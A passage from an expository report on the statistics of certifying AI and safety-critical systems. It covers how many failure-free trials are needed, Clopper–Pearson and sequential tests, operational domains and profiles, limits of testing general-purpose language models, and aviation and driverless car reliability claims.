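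They list typical mistakes from their audits, though not how often each occurred:

- Developers trained and tested a system only on data from the German-speaking countries, although they meant it for use throughout Europe.
- The domain definition ignored technical details of the recording equipment.
- The data under-represented some groups. In one variant, developers put filters over ordinary images to imitate certain operating conditions and never collected images taken in those conditions.
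- The test data did not represent the actual domain, or the distribution had shifted since someone collected them.
- The test set was too small to support a confident conclusion.

A small test set produces a high upper bound, but the other mistakes don't show up in the calculation. A developer could run 3,000 trials on Austrian data without a failure, report a bound of 1 in 1,000, and have no evidence about the system's failure rate in Portugal.

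The catalogue is not part of an accredited certification scheme, and passing it does not satisfy the AI Act's assessment, though Schweighofer and colleagues expect the catalogue to meet the coming standards. They point out that Article 10 of the Act requires representative data, but that nobody has yet defined what this means for the complex datasets used in machine learning. They propose treating test data as representative if testers drew them independently and at random according to the written definition. This makes the requirement checkable, but which data count as representative then depends on the definition, which the developer writes.

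### What a developer gains by narrowing the domain

A developer whose test covered only Austria can collect more data or claim less, and claiming less is often the honest choice. If the dose assistant's company limits the domain to adults, the failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000, which raises the chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a failure to 74%. The company still needs the same number of trials, because that number depends on the acceptable failure rate and the confidence level, not on the breadth of the domain.

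The patients gain only if the product enforces the boundary. Suppose the terms of use limit the assistant to questions about adults, but it still answers every question, and parents keep asking about their children. If 20% of questions concern children, the failure rate in use is 0.0021, even though the certificate is accurate for questions about adults. The regulator could count any answer to a question outside the domain as a failure, or require the assistant to detect and refuse such questions. Schweighofer and colleagues ask developers to define the anomalous situations their system may encounter and to test the detector on samples from each.

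Testing the detector separately is important because the assistant can meet the limit on its overall failure rate even when the detector misses many questions. If 200 of 1,000 questions were about children and the detector missed 80 of them (40%), the assistant would still meet the limit across the 880 questions it answered. But the parents who asked those 80 questions would face a 1-in-100 chance of a dangerous answer.

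A developer can also change the domain after seeing the results. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 500, twice the limit, for each of 200 equally popular medicines. The company asks 3,100 questions and gets 6 dangerous answers, about the expected number, each concerning a different medicine. It then removes those 6 medicines from the domain. About 3,007 questions remain, all answered safely, and the rule of three gives an upper bound just below 1 in 1,000. But the true failure rate on the remaining 194 medicines is still 1 in 500.

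This works because a developer can almost always find some boundary that leaves the failures outside. Requiring a plausible explanation for the new boundary doesn't prevent this, since engineers can usually think of one. The regulator therefore has to insist that the company fix the domain before the test and that any new domain be tested on a new sample. Narrowing the domain after a failed test is then legitimate, but it requires another 3,000 questions. The regulator could also ask the company to publish the share of expected questions that the domain covers, 80% in the adults-only case, so that buyers can see how much the claim leaves out.

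### Separate bounds for each group

Leaving children out protects the certificate more than it protects children. An alternative is to keep them in the domain and give them a bound of their own. With several groups, the overall failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of use:

> *p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

If every group's failure rate is at or below δ, the overall rate is too, whatever each group's share of the questions, so the regulator no longer needs to know how many questions concern children. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the system's reliability within each group stays the same, an engineer can also calculate its reliability for a new customer from that customer's shares, without new tests.

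They also say that an operator that wants to predict its total losses across many plants can use an average profile, but a safety system in a dangerous plant that needs its own licence has to be judged on that plant's profile. They warn that software people use in very different ways, such as a spreadsheet, may have no actual user with the average profile. A children's ward that adopted the dose assistant would have an unusual profile.

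Bounding the failure rate separately for each group takes many trials. If 1% of questions are about children, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and 30 answers without a failure support an upper bound of only 10%. To collect 3,000 questions about children this way, testers would have to ask 300,000 questions. Sampling each group separately would take fewer, but each group would still need about 3,000 trials without a failure to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000.

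The number rises further if the company wants 95% confidence that all its group bounds hold at once, just as it does when the company sets separate limits for two kinds of harm. The remedy is the same, and Schweighofer and colleagues call it the Bonferroni correction. It divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the bounds, so with ten groups, each bound needs 99.5% confidence.

| Groups | Total trials at 95% confidence for each group | Total trials at 95% confidence for all groups together |
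|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 2 | 5,990 | 7,376 |
| 5 | 14,975 | 23,015 |
| 10 | 29,950 | 52,960 |

The correction is necessary if the company may advertise whichever groups pass, because ten tests give ten chances of a lucky pass. If the regulator instead approves the assistant only when every group passes, no correction is needed. An assistant that is too dangerous for children would have to pass the children's test to be approved, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% however many other groups there are.

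Requiring every group to pass can also lead to good products being rejected. An assistant that errs on only 1 question in 10,000 in every group has a 74% chance of answering 2,995 questions without an error. With ten groups, its chance of passing all of them is only 5%, even though its error rate is a tenth of the limit. Allowing a few errors per group would help, but each group would then need more questions.

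The list of groups also has no natural end. Four age bands, two sexes, and the presence or absence of kidney disease and liver disease give 32 combinations, which would require about 96,000 trials even without any correction. It is probably sensible to choose, before the test, a few groups for which there is a medical reason to expect a different failure rate. Most pharmacists would include children and people with kidney disease.

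### General-purpose language models

The dose assistant has one job, and people have long asked pharmacists about doses, so its testers have some basis for a profile. Testers of a general-purpose language model have no such record for most of what people may ask it. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1997 that forecasts of how people will use a new interactive system are often inaccurate, because users use the new functions in unforeseen ways. Programmers, schoolchildren and novelists will send the same model very different prompts, and testers cannot know in advance what the mix will be next year.

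Nessler and colleagues offer a partial solution. They think a chat assistant's responses to typical first prompts can be tested, and that such prompts could serve as a certifiable domain. They are much more pessimistic about the rest of the conversation. The input to a medical system comes from measurements of a patient, and the input to a self-driving car comes from its surroundings, but the users of a chat assistant write whatever they like. If they dislike the reply, they rephrase the request or add another until they get what they want. Nessler and colleagues call this a directed search, and regard the user as an attacker in the technical sense even when the user means well. We can't predict what such a search will find by testing the assistant on randomly drawn prompts.

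This argument seems right about deliberate searches but too pessimistic about ordinary follow-up questions. Littlewood and Strigini advise testers to treat a whole sequence of inputs as one trial when each input depends on the ones before it, and a conversation is such a sequence. But testers can't simply replay logged conversations, because a user's second message was a response to the old model's first reply and may make no sense after the new model's reply. Testers would need live users, who are slow and expensive, or simulated users, who may behave differently from real people.

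Deliberate attacks remain a problem even if testers include them in the profile, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* allows. Suppose one phrasing always produces a dangerous answer and appears in 1 prompt in 10,000. It adds 0.0001 to the failure rate. If the phrasing spreads on social media until it appears in 1 prompt in 500, it adds 0.002, twice the dose assistant's limit, although the model hasn't changed. Attackers repeat whatever works, so the share of successful attacks in last month's logs predicts next month's share poorly.

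A developer can still make narrower claims about a general-purpose model. It can bound the failure rate on first prompts drawn from a stated month's logs. An auditor with access to the logs could check this bound, but it applies to later use only if the mix of prompts stays the same. The developer can also certify a product built on the model for one kind of use, with a working filter that blocks all other uses. The dose assistant could be such a product, but its certificate would not cover the underlying model.

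## Computing the number of trials and the pass rule

Once testers have defined a failure, an acceptable failure rate δ and a profile to draw questions from, they can calculate how many questions to ask. The calculation limits the chance of a *false pass*, a system passing although its failure rate exceeds δ. It also gives the chance of a *false fail*, a system failing although its rate is below δ. A false pass exposes patients to a dangerous product, while a false fail wastes the company's test and may keep a good product from the public.

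### The zero-failure rule

A system with failure rate *p* gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, which depends on how the testers run them, it gets through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls as *p* rises, so no system above the limit has a better chance than (1 − δ)ⁿ. The regulator wants that chance to be at most α:

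> (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α, which means *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ)

For the dose assistant, ln 0.05 is −2.9957 and ln 0.999 is −0.0010005. Dividing the first by the second gives 2,994.2, so the company has to ask 2,995 questions and get no dangerous answers. The rule of three is the same calculation with both logarithms rounded.

| Acceptable rate δ | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
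|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 299.6 million | 460.5 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.996 billion | 4.605 billion |

A tenfold stricter limit needs ten times as many trials, so most test programmes cannot run enough trials for the last rows. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study for Finland's nuclear regulator, calculated that a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 6,900 trials at 99.9% confidence and 9,200 at 99.99%. Each additional nine of confidence therefore adds about 2,300 trials at that limit.

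A requirement still has to state the confidence level. The Finnish rules that Korhonen and colleagues quote required a reactor's emergency shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". A supplier who read that as 95% would plan about 300,000 trials, while an inspector who read it as 99% would expect about 460,000.

### Allowing some failures

A test can also permit a few failures. If the system passes with at most *k* failures in *n* trials, its chance of passing is the sum of its chances of exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* failures. The binomial distribution gives each of these, and the requirement becomes

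> Σ C(*n*, *i*) δⁱ (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. With *k* = 0 this is the zero-failure rule. With *k* = 5, δ = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the smallest *n* that works is 10,511.

To find the Clopper–Pearson upper bound after the test, the tester solves the same sum for the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have a probability of exactly α. Three failures in 10,511 trials give a bound of about 0.00074. In a spreadsheet, the bound at 95% confidence after *x* failures is BETA.INV(0.95, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*). Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, state that the bound is at or below the limit exactly when the sum, taken up to the observed number of failures, is at or below α. A regulator can therefore write the pass rule as "at most 5 failures in 10,511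 trials" or as "an upper bound of at most 0.001 after 10,511 trials", and the same systems will pass.

Many programs report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower end. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, uses a version that assigns half of α to each end. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is then a 97.5% upper bound, and a company that used it would need to run about 700 more questions than necessary.

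The Clopper–Pearson method needs no large-sample approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof of the mirror-image case, a lower bound on a success rate, for every number of trials and every true rate. The actual confidence is usually somewhat higher than the stated level because the number of failures allowed must be a whole number. Suppose the company asks 4,000 questions. An assistant at the limit has a 1.8% chance of passing if no failures are allowed and a 9.1% chance if one is allowed. The chance must be no more than 5%, so the company has to allow none, which makes its own product more likely to fail than it would be with 2,995 questions, also with no failures allowed. The company should have chosen either 2,995 questions or 4,742, the smallest number that permits one failure.

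Allowing a first failure adds more trials than allowing a fifth. At 99% confidence, Korhonen and colleagues list totals of 4,602 trials for no failures, 6,635 for one, 8,402 for two and 13,104 for five. They used a Bayesian formula that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, which always needs exactly one trial fewer than Clopper–Pearson. They remark that common sense suggests the opposite pattern, since an inspector trusts software less with each failure and would want a larger increase in trials after each one. The arithmetic is right if the system doesn't change, because a longer test measures the failure rate more precisely, so the system can pass with an observed rate closer to the limit.

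An inspector who finds this too lenient can use a stricter rule that Littlewood and Wright recommended in 1995. It requires a high probability that every demand in the next batch will succeed. With a batch of 46 demands and a probability of 99%, each failure adds about 4,600 trials, more than twice as many as the ordinary bound requires. According to Korhonen and colleagues, the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used this type of rule.

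### Hours of running

For software that runs continuously, testers count failures over a number of hours, *T*. If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a system at a limit of δ per hour has a probability of e^(−δ*T*) of running for *T* hours without one. The zero-failure rule becomes

> *T* ≥ ln(1/α) / δ

or 2,996 hours for a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. If the test allows *k* failures, the condition is

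> Σ e^(−δ*T*) (δ*T*)ⁱ / *i*! ≤ α, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*

At 95% confidence, δ*T* must be at least 3.00 for no failures, and at least 4.74, 6.30, 7.75, 9.15 and 10.51 for one to five failures respectively. When δ is small, dividing these values by δ also closely approximates the number of separate trials needed. For example, five failures at δ = 0.001 require about 10,510 trials.

The constant failure rate is a strong assumption. It makes the process what Ladkin and Littlewood call memoryless, meaning that if the mean time to the next failure is 1,000 hours now, it will still be 1,000 hours after an hour without failure. Under this assumption, ten copies of a program running for 300 hours each provide as much evidence as one copy running for 3,000 hours. But if the program slowly fills its memory and crashes after 500 hours, the ten short runs will not reveal the fault.

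Aviation regulators use rules of this kind for drones. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) guidance *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, a designer can demonstrate a drone's reliability with 30, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 hours without a failure, depending on which of four assurance levels applies. The CAA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* gives the corresponding targets, from 10⁻¹ failures per flight hour at the lowest level to 10⁻⁴ at the highest, so the hours follow the rule of three. The same document doesn't require the designer to show that the binomial assumption holds, so the 95% confidence is less secure than it looks.

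The US Federal Aviation Administration also requires a run without failures. When a commenter on its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, a 38-pound delivery drone, asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable in testing, the FAA replied that none was. It requires fewer hours of testing for a drone that sprays crops in the countryside than for the same drone delivering parcels in a city, but it agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance.

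### What a strict plan costs a good system

A run without failures sounds like the most demanding requirement, but its protection against a system at the limit is the same as that of a longer test with some failures allowed. What changes is the treatment of good systems. Each plan in this table gives an assistant exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 a 5% chance of passing:

| Failures allowed | Questions | Chance of passing at a rate of 0.0001 | At 0.0002 | At 0.0005 |
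|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 99.9% | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 16,959 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |

An assistant with half the permitted failure rate fails the shortest test more than three times in four. For an assistant with a tenth of the permitted rate, allowing five failures almost eliminates the risk of a false fail but requires 3.5 times as many questions. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to judge each answer, marking takes about 250 hours for the shortest test and 880 hours for the test that allows five failures.

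The closer the true rate is to the limit, the longer the test has to be. To give an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.0005 an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 19,400 questions, with 12 failures allowed. At 0.0008 it needs about 141,000 questions, with 121 allowed. Priye and colleagues found the same effect for *selective predictors*, systems that answer only when they appear reliable enough. They limited wrong answers to 10% and certified 50 groups of cases at once, aiming for an 80% chance of passing in each group. Each group needed 450 cases when the true error rate was 5%, and 13,407 when it was 9%. Certifying 50 groups instead of one only raised the requirement from 179 cases to 450.

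A company can therefore do much less testing if it improves its product first. The shortest test is reasonable for a company that expects its failure rate to be far below the limit, or one that can tolerate an occasional false fail. A product that is only somewhat better than required passes or fails this test largely by chance.

The longer test protects patients at least as well as the shortest one. An assistant whose failure rate is twice the limit has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing the shortest test, and almost no chance of passing with five failures in 10,511 trials. The longer test also tends to produce some dangerous answers for engineers to study. A regulator might still forbid the longer plans, because approving an assistant that gave five dangerous answers during its test is harder to explain to the public than approving one that gave none. The FAA's position is easier to defend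 for drones, where every failure in testing may be a crash.

### Other ways to calculate the bound

The usual textbook formula for a margin of error relies on the normal distribution and is unreliable when failures are rare. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008), which covers the testing of control systems, argues against using it because the true confidence can be far below the stated level even in very large samples. If no trial fails, the margin is zero, and so is the upper bound on the failure rate. If 1 of 3,000 test questions gets a dangerous answer, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0009, which would pass the dose assistant, but the exact bound is about 0.0016. A regulator who used the formula with 3,000 questions would pass an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 20% of the time instead of 5%.

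*Hoeffding's inequality* has the opposite fault. It applies to the average of any independent measurements between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). If there are no failures, *t* has to equal δ, which gives

> *n* = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

For the dose assistant, that is about 1.5 million questions, 500 times as many as the exact calculation requires to support the same claim. Both calculations are valid. Hoeffding's inequality requires more questions because it allows for the most variable measurements possible, such as flips of a fair coin, while events that happen once in 1,000 trials vary far less.

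Hoeffding's inequality wastes fewer trials when the limit on the failure rate is lenient, but at δ = 0.1 it still needs 150 trials without a failure, against 29 for the exact rule. It is useful where the exact rule doesn't apply, for instance when testers give each answer a harm score between 0 and 1 and want to bound the average. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding when a language model should answer a question, provides both a Clopper–Pearson and a Hoeffding-style bound on the failure rate. When each trial is recorded only as a failure or not, testers should use Clopper–Pearson.

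### Stopping early

Testers can always stop a fixed plan once the system has failed more times than the plan allows, because the result can no longer change. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 100 will, on average, fail a zero-failure test after about 100 questions.

Extending the test in order to pass, however, raises the chance of passing an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Suppose the company plans to ask 2,995 questions and gets one dangerous answer. It sees in the table that a test of 4,742 questions allows one failure, so it continues to 4,742. After a second dangerous answer it continues to 6,294, and so on. Each of these plans, if chosen in advance, has a 5% chance of passing an assistant at the limit. But each extension gives the assistant another chance to pass, so the probability rises to 7.6% with one extension, 9.4% with two and about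 13% with five. If the company could keep extending the test indefinitely, the assistant would eventually pass.

The same thing happens if testers compute a fixed-size bound after every hundred questions and stop when they like the answer. *AdapBench* (2026), a method for shortening speed tests of software, reports that the false-positive guarantee collapses "under peeking". Korhonen and colleagues calculate how many further trials to run after each failure, much as the company does. Their Bayesian version is defensible, since a Bayesian probability doesn't depend on why the testers stopped. But the classical bound they set beside it loses its stated confidence when testers extend the test in response to failures.

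A *sequential test* solves the problem by making early stopping part of the plan. Korhonen and colleagues describe the classic form, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses a good failure rate, such as 0.0001, and an unacceptable one, here the limit of 0.001. After each question, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at the good rate than at the limit. A safe answer multiplies this ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a dangerous answer divides it by 10. The test continues until the ratio either reaches 20, in which case the assistant passes, or drops to 1/20, in which case it fails.

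With these settings, an assistant that gives no dangerous answers passes after 3,327 questions. Each dangerous answer adds 2,558 to that number, and two within the first 1,789 questions end the test with a fail. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.0001 passes 98% of the time and needs about 4,200 questions on average. The fixed plan with nearly the same pass rate, which allows up to two failures in 6,294 questions, takes about 50% more questions. The test averages about 2,500 questions for an assistant with a failure rate at the limit, and about 5,500 for one with a rate of 0.0004. Since a single test can run much longer than the average, Korhonen and colleagues suggest capping its length. To keep the chance of a false pass at or below 5%, the regulator should count a test that reaches the cap undecided as a fail.

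Constant checking does no harm here because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the assistant is better than the limit. If the assistant is at the limit, the bets are fair, and if it is worse, they are unfavourable. The gambler's money doesn't grow on average in either case, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This result, *Ville's inequality*, covers the entire test, so testers may look at the ratio after every answer. Allowing this adds about 330 questions to a test with no failures.

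The betting approach can also produce an upper bound that testers may read at any time, by running a separate bet against each possible failure rate. Statisticians call the series of bounds a *confidence sequence*. A cruder way to build one is to divide α among all possible stopping points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of how neural networks work, assigns 6α/(π²*n*²) to the *n*th trial and applies Hoeffding's inequality at that level. This method is valid at any stopping time, but the dose assistant would need to answer about 19 million questions without a failure. Here the choice of method affects the number of trials far more than the decision to allow early stopping does.

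Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use betting to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. Their method bounds the probability that the next use of a system will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. On recorded sessions with AI coding assistants, it gave tighter bounds than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checking. This probability is useful to developers who fix each kind of failure as they find it, or prepare for its return, but it can't replace the failure rate. An assistant whose only mistake is confusing the same two drugs in 1 answer out of 100 has almost no chance of producing a new kind of failure after a few thousand questions, but its failure rate is still ten times the dose limit.

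### Drawing cases from a finite list

The binomial formulas assume that each trial has the same chance of failure regardless of earlier results. Ladkin and Littlewood note that drawing balls from an urn meets this assumption only if each ball goes back before the next draw. Testers who pick questions from a finite list usually don't ask the same question twice, so their trials don't meet it.

Suppose the company has 10,000 logged questions and wants to claim that at most 1 in 1,000 of them gets a dangerous answer. Ten bad questions would be acceptable and 11 would not. With *N* questions on the list and *M* bad ones, the chance that *n* different questions include no bad one is

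> C(*N* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

and the company needs the smallest *n* for which this is at most 0.05 when *M* is 11. The answer is 2,383, about 600 fewer than for independent draws, because every question asked leaves fewer places for a bad one to hide. A list of 3,000 questions needs 1,581. With 100,000 questions the saving almost disappears, and the company has to ask 2,922. Testers who ignore all this and ask 2,995 are safe, since a clean run is never more likely without replacement than with it.

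The smaller numbers are enough only for a claim about the list itself. If the company drew the 10,000 questions at random from the profile and wants a bound for the whole profile, it still needs to test 2,995 of them. Many language models also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. The same question can then pass once and fail another time, so even asking every question on the list once won't determine the assistant's failure rate on the list. In that case testers should use the binomial formula, treating each trial as a random question followed by a random answer.

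### Choosing δ, α, *k* and *n* together

The regulator should decide the first two values and can leave the others to the company, as long as the company commits to them before the test.

1. Set δ from the harm that a failure does, without regard to what the test will cost.
2. Set α from the harm that a false pass would do. Korhonen and colleagues advise choosing the confidence level by the consequences of a wrong judgement, and going from 95% to 99% adds only about half as many trials again to a zero-failure test.
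3. Choose a failure rate that the system can plausibly achieve, and decide how likely a system with that rate should be to pass. The dose company might hope for 0.0002 and want a 90% chance.
4. Starting from *k* = 0, find the smallest *n* that keeps the chance of a pass at the limit to α or less, then calculate the chance of a pass at the hoped-for rate. Raise *k* by one and repeat until that chance is high enough. For the dose company, two failures give 87% and three give 93%, so it should plan 7,752 questions and allow three dangerous answers.
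5. Compare *n* with the budget. If the test is too expensive, the company can improve the product, accept a higher risk of a false fail or switch to a sequential test. It can't relax δ or α.
6. Write down *k*, *n* and the stopping rule, and file them with the regulator before the first question.

The hoped-for rate in step 3 is the weakest part of the calculation, because the company doesn't know its true rate and a small pilot won't reveal it. Five hundred pilot questions without a dangerous answer only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6%. A pilot is better at showing that the hoped-for rate is too optimistic. If the rate were 0.0002, the company would have only a 10% chance of seeing any dangerous answer in 500 questions, so if it sees one, it should probably postpone the test and find out why. The pilot questions don't count towards the 7,752, since the company has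 already seen how the assistant answers them.

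## Rates too low for testing alone, and evidence from outside the test

One pharmacist could mark the dose company's 7,752 answers in about four months. The limit for a catastrophic failure in aviation is a million times stricter than the company's, and no test programme can run enough trials to show that a system meets it. Engineers have therefore looked for evidence outside the test, such as the record of bug fixes, the quality of the design and the performance of earlier products.

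### How long the tests would take

In 1993 Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies. By the zero-failure rule, the 10,000 copies would have to run even longer, about 342 years without a failure, to support the limit at 95% confidence.

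Testing faster than real time helps only when a computer can test inputs faster than the system receives them in use. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Flight-control software receives 10 or more inputs a second, so the same computer saves no time. Butler and Finelli add that systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computing per input, and that testers need time to decide whether each output is correct.

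A failure-rate limit can be too low to verify by testing without being excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

### Extrapolating from bug fixes

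Developers usually fix a program when it fails and then carry on testing. A *reliability growth model* fits a trend to the successive failure rates and uses it to predict the rate after the latest fix. If the trend were reliable, developers could claim a very low failure rate without a long test of the final version.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix divides the failure rate by about four, so the program would meet the flight limit after 23 fixes. But engineers can't fix a bug until it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At 10 inputs a second, that failure would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.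 The first program's estimate also assumes that a line through six points stays accurate while the failure rate falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

The wait is so long because frequent bugs show up first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

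A fix can also introduce a new bug, which may be worse than the old one. Most growth models assume that this doesn't happen, or that it averages out. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several growth models to 51 months of test data from Waymo, a driverless car company. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the software. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated that the car had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, because the latest software change may have broken the trend and nobody would know until the next failure.

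### Bayesian reasoning reaches a similar limit

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run perfectly. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program runs for *t* hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without one is

> *t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the program has a 50% chance of surviving a million more only if they believed roughly that before the test.

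Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify such a strong belief, such as the development method's success on earlier products. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and the observer had no prior opinion of it, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed again. Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes, all on products similar to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

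Redundancy is another candidate. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But some inputs are hard for any team to handle, so the failures tend to overlap. If a tenth of each version's failures are on inputs where the other also fails, both fail on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Experiments have found that separate versions improve reliability by much less than independence would imply. Measuring the overlap for a particular pair of programs requires observing joint failures, which is the original problem of measuring a very low failure rate by testing.

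Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If the proof itself contains an error, the true failure rate could be anything. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence with a long failure-free test would increase confidence somewhat, but by far less than the most demanding requirements need.

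About twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about whether the simulator and the oracle could be trusted rather than about the number of trials. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, a hundred times less often than the one at Sizewell B.

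They also clarified that they had not proposed a fixed limit on credible claims, although many people had cited their work for one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system, since the feasible claim depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. They criticized aviation for demanding a very low failure probability that it couldn't verify, then certifying software by a method that didn't establish it. Others had used the same infeasibility result to defend that practice.

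### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Even a failure as common as a road death can take years of testing to bound. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to this rate in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

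Estimating the cars' death rate would take even more driving. If the true rate equalled the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, at 77 and 190 per 100 million miles of human driving, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match those rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, for deaths and injuries, developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

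Driverless Future, a website about automated driving, criticises this calculation for counting deaths, since a single crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. Counting fatal crashes in 2015 instead gives 1.03 per 100 million miles, which raises the requirement slightly, to 291 million miles. The website also argues that a mile is a poor unit, because about a quarter of American miles are on interstate highways but only about 12% of fatal crashes happen there. A company could therefore accumulate easy miles quickly unless the regulator fixes the operational profile.

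A more important criticism is that a car that rarely injures anyone probably rarely kills anyone, so a few million miles of injury data should be some evidence about deaths. This is plausible, but bounding the death rate this way requires knowing how many injury crashes there are for each fatal one. The ratio we have comes from human drivers, and a driverless car may make different mistakes. For example, it might stop perfectly at every junction and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry at 70 miles per hour.

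Driverless Future also objects that the failure rate isn't constant, because a developer can correct a fault in every car at once or ground the whole fleet. This is true, but it weakens the claim as well as the calculation, because miles driven by last year's software are evidence about this year's only if the updates haven't made it worse.

### What the published miles support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Its safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would cover the 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. These cars were already carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release still stands.

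Waymo compares its crash rates, counting crashes regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Per million miles, it reports 0.67 injury crashes, against 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, against 0.21. Its percentages imply that it had 3 of these serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The next table applies the rule for hours of running to miles, using the number of serious crashes that Waymo's figures imply for each city.

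| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Upper bound per million miles, 95% confidence | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
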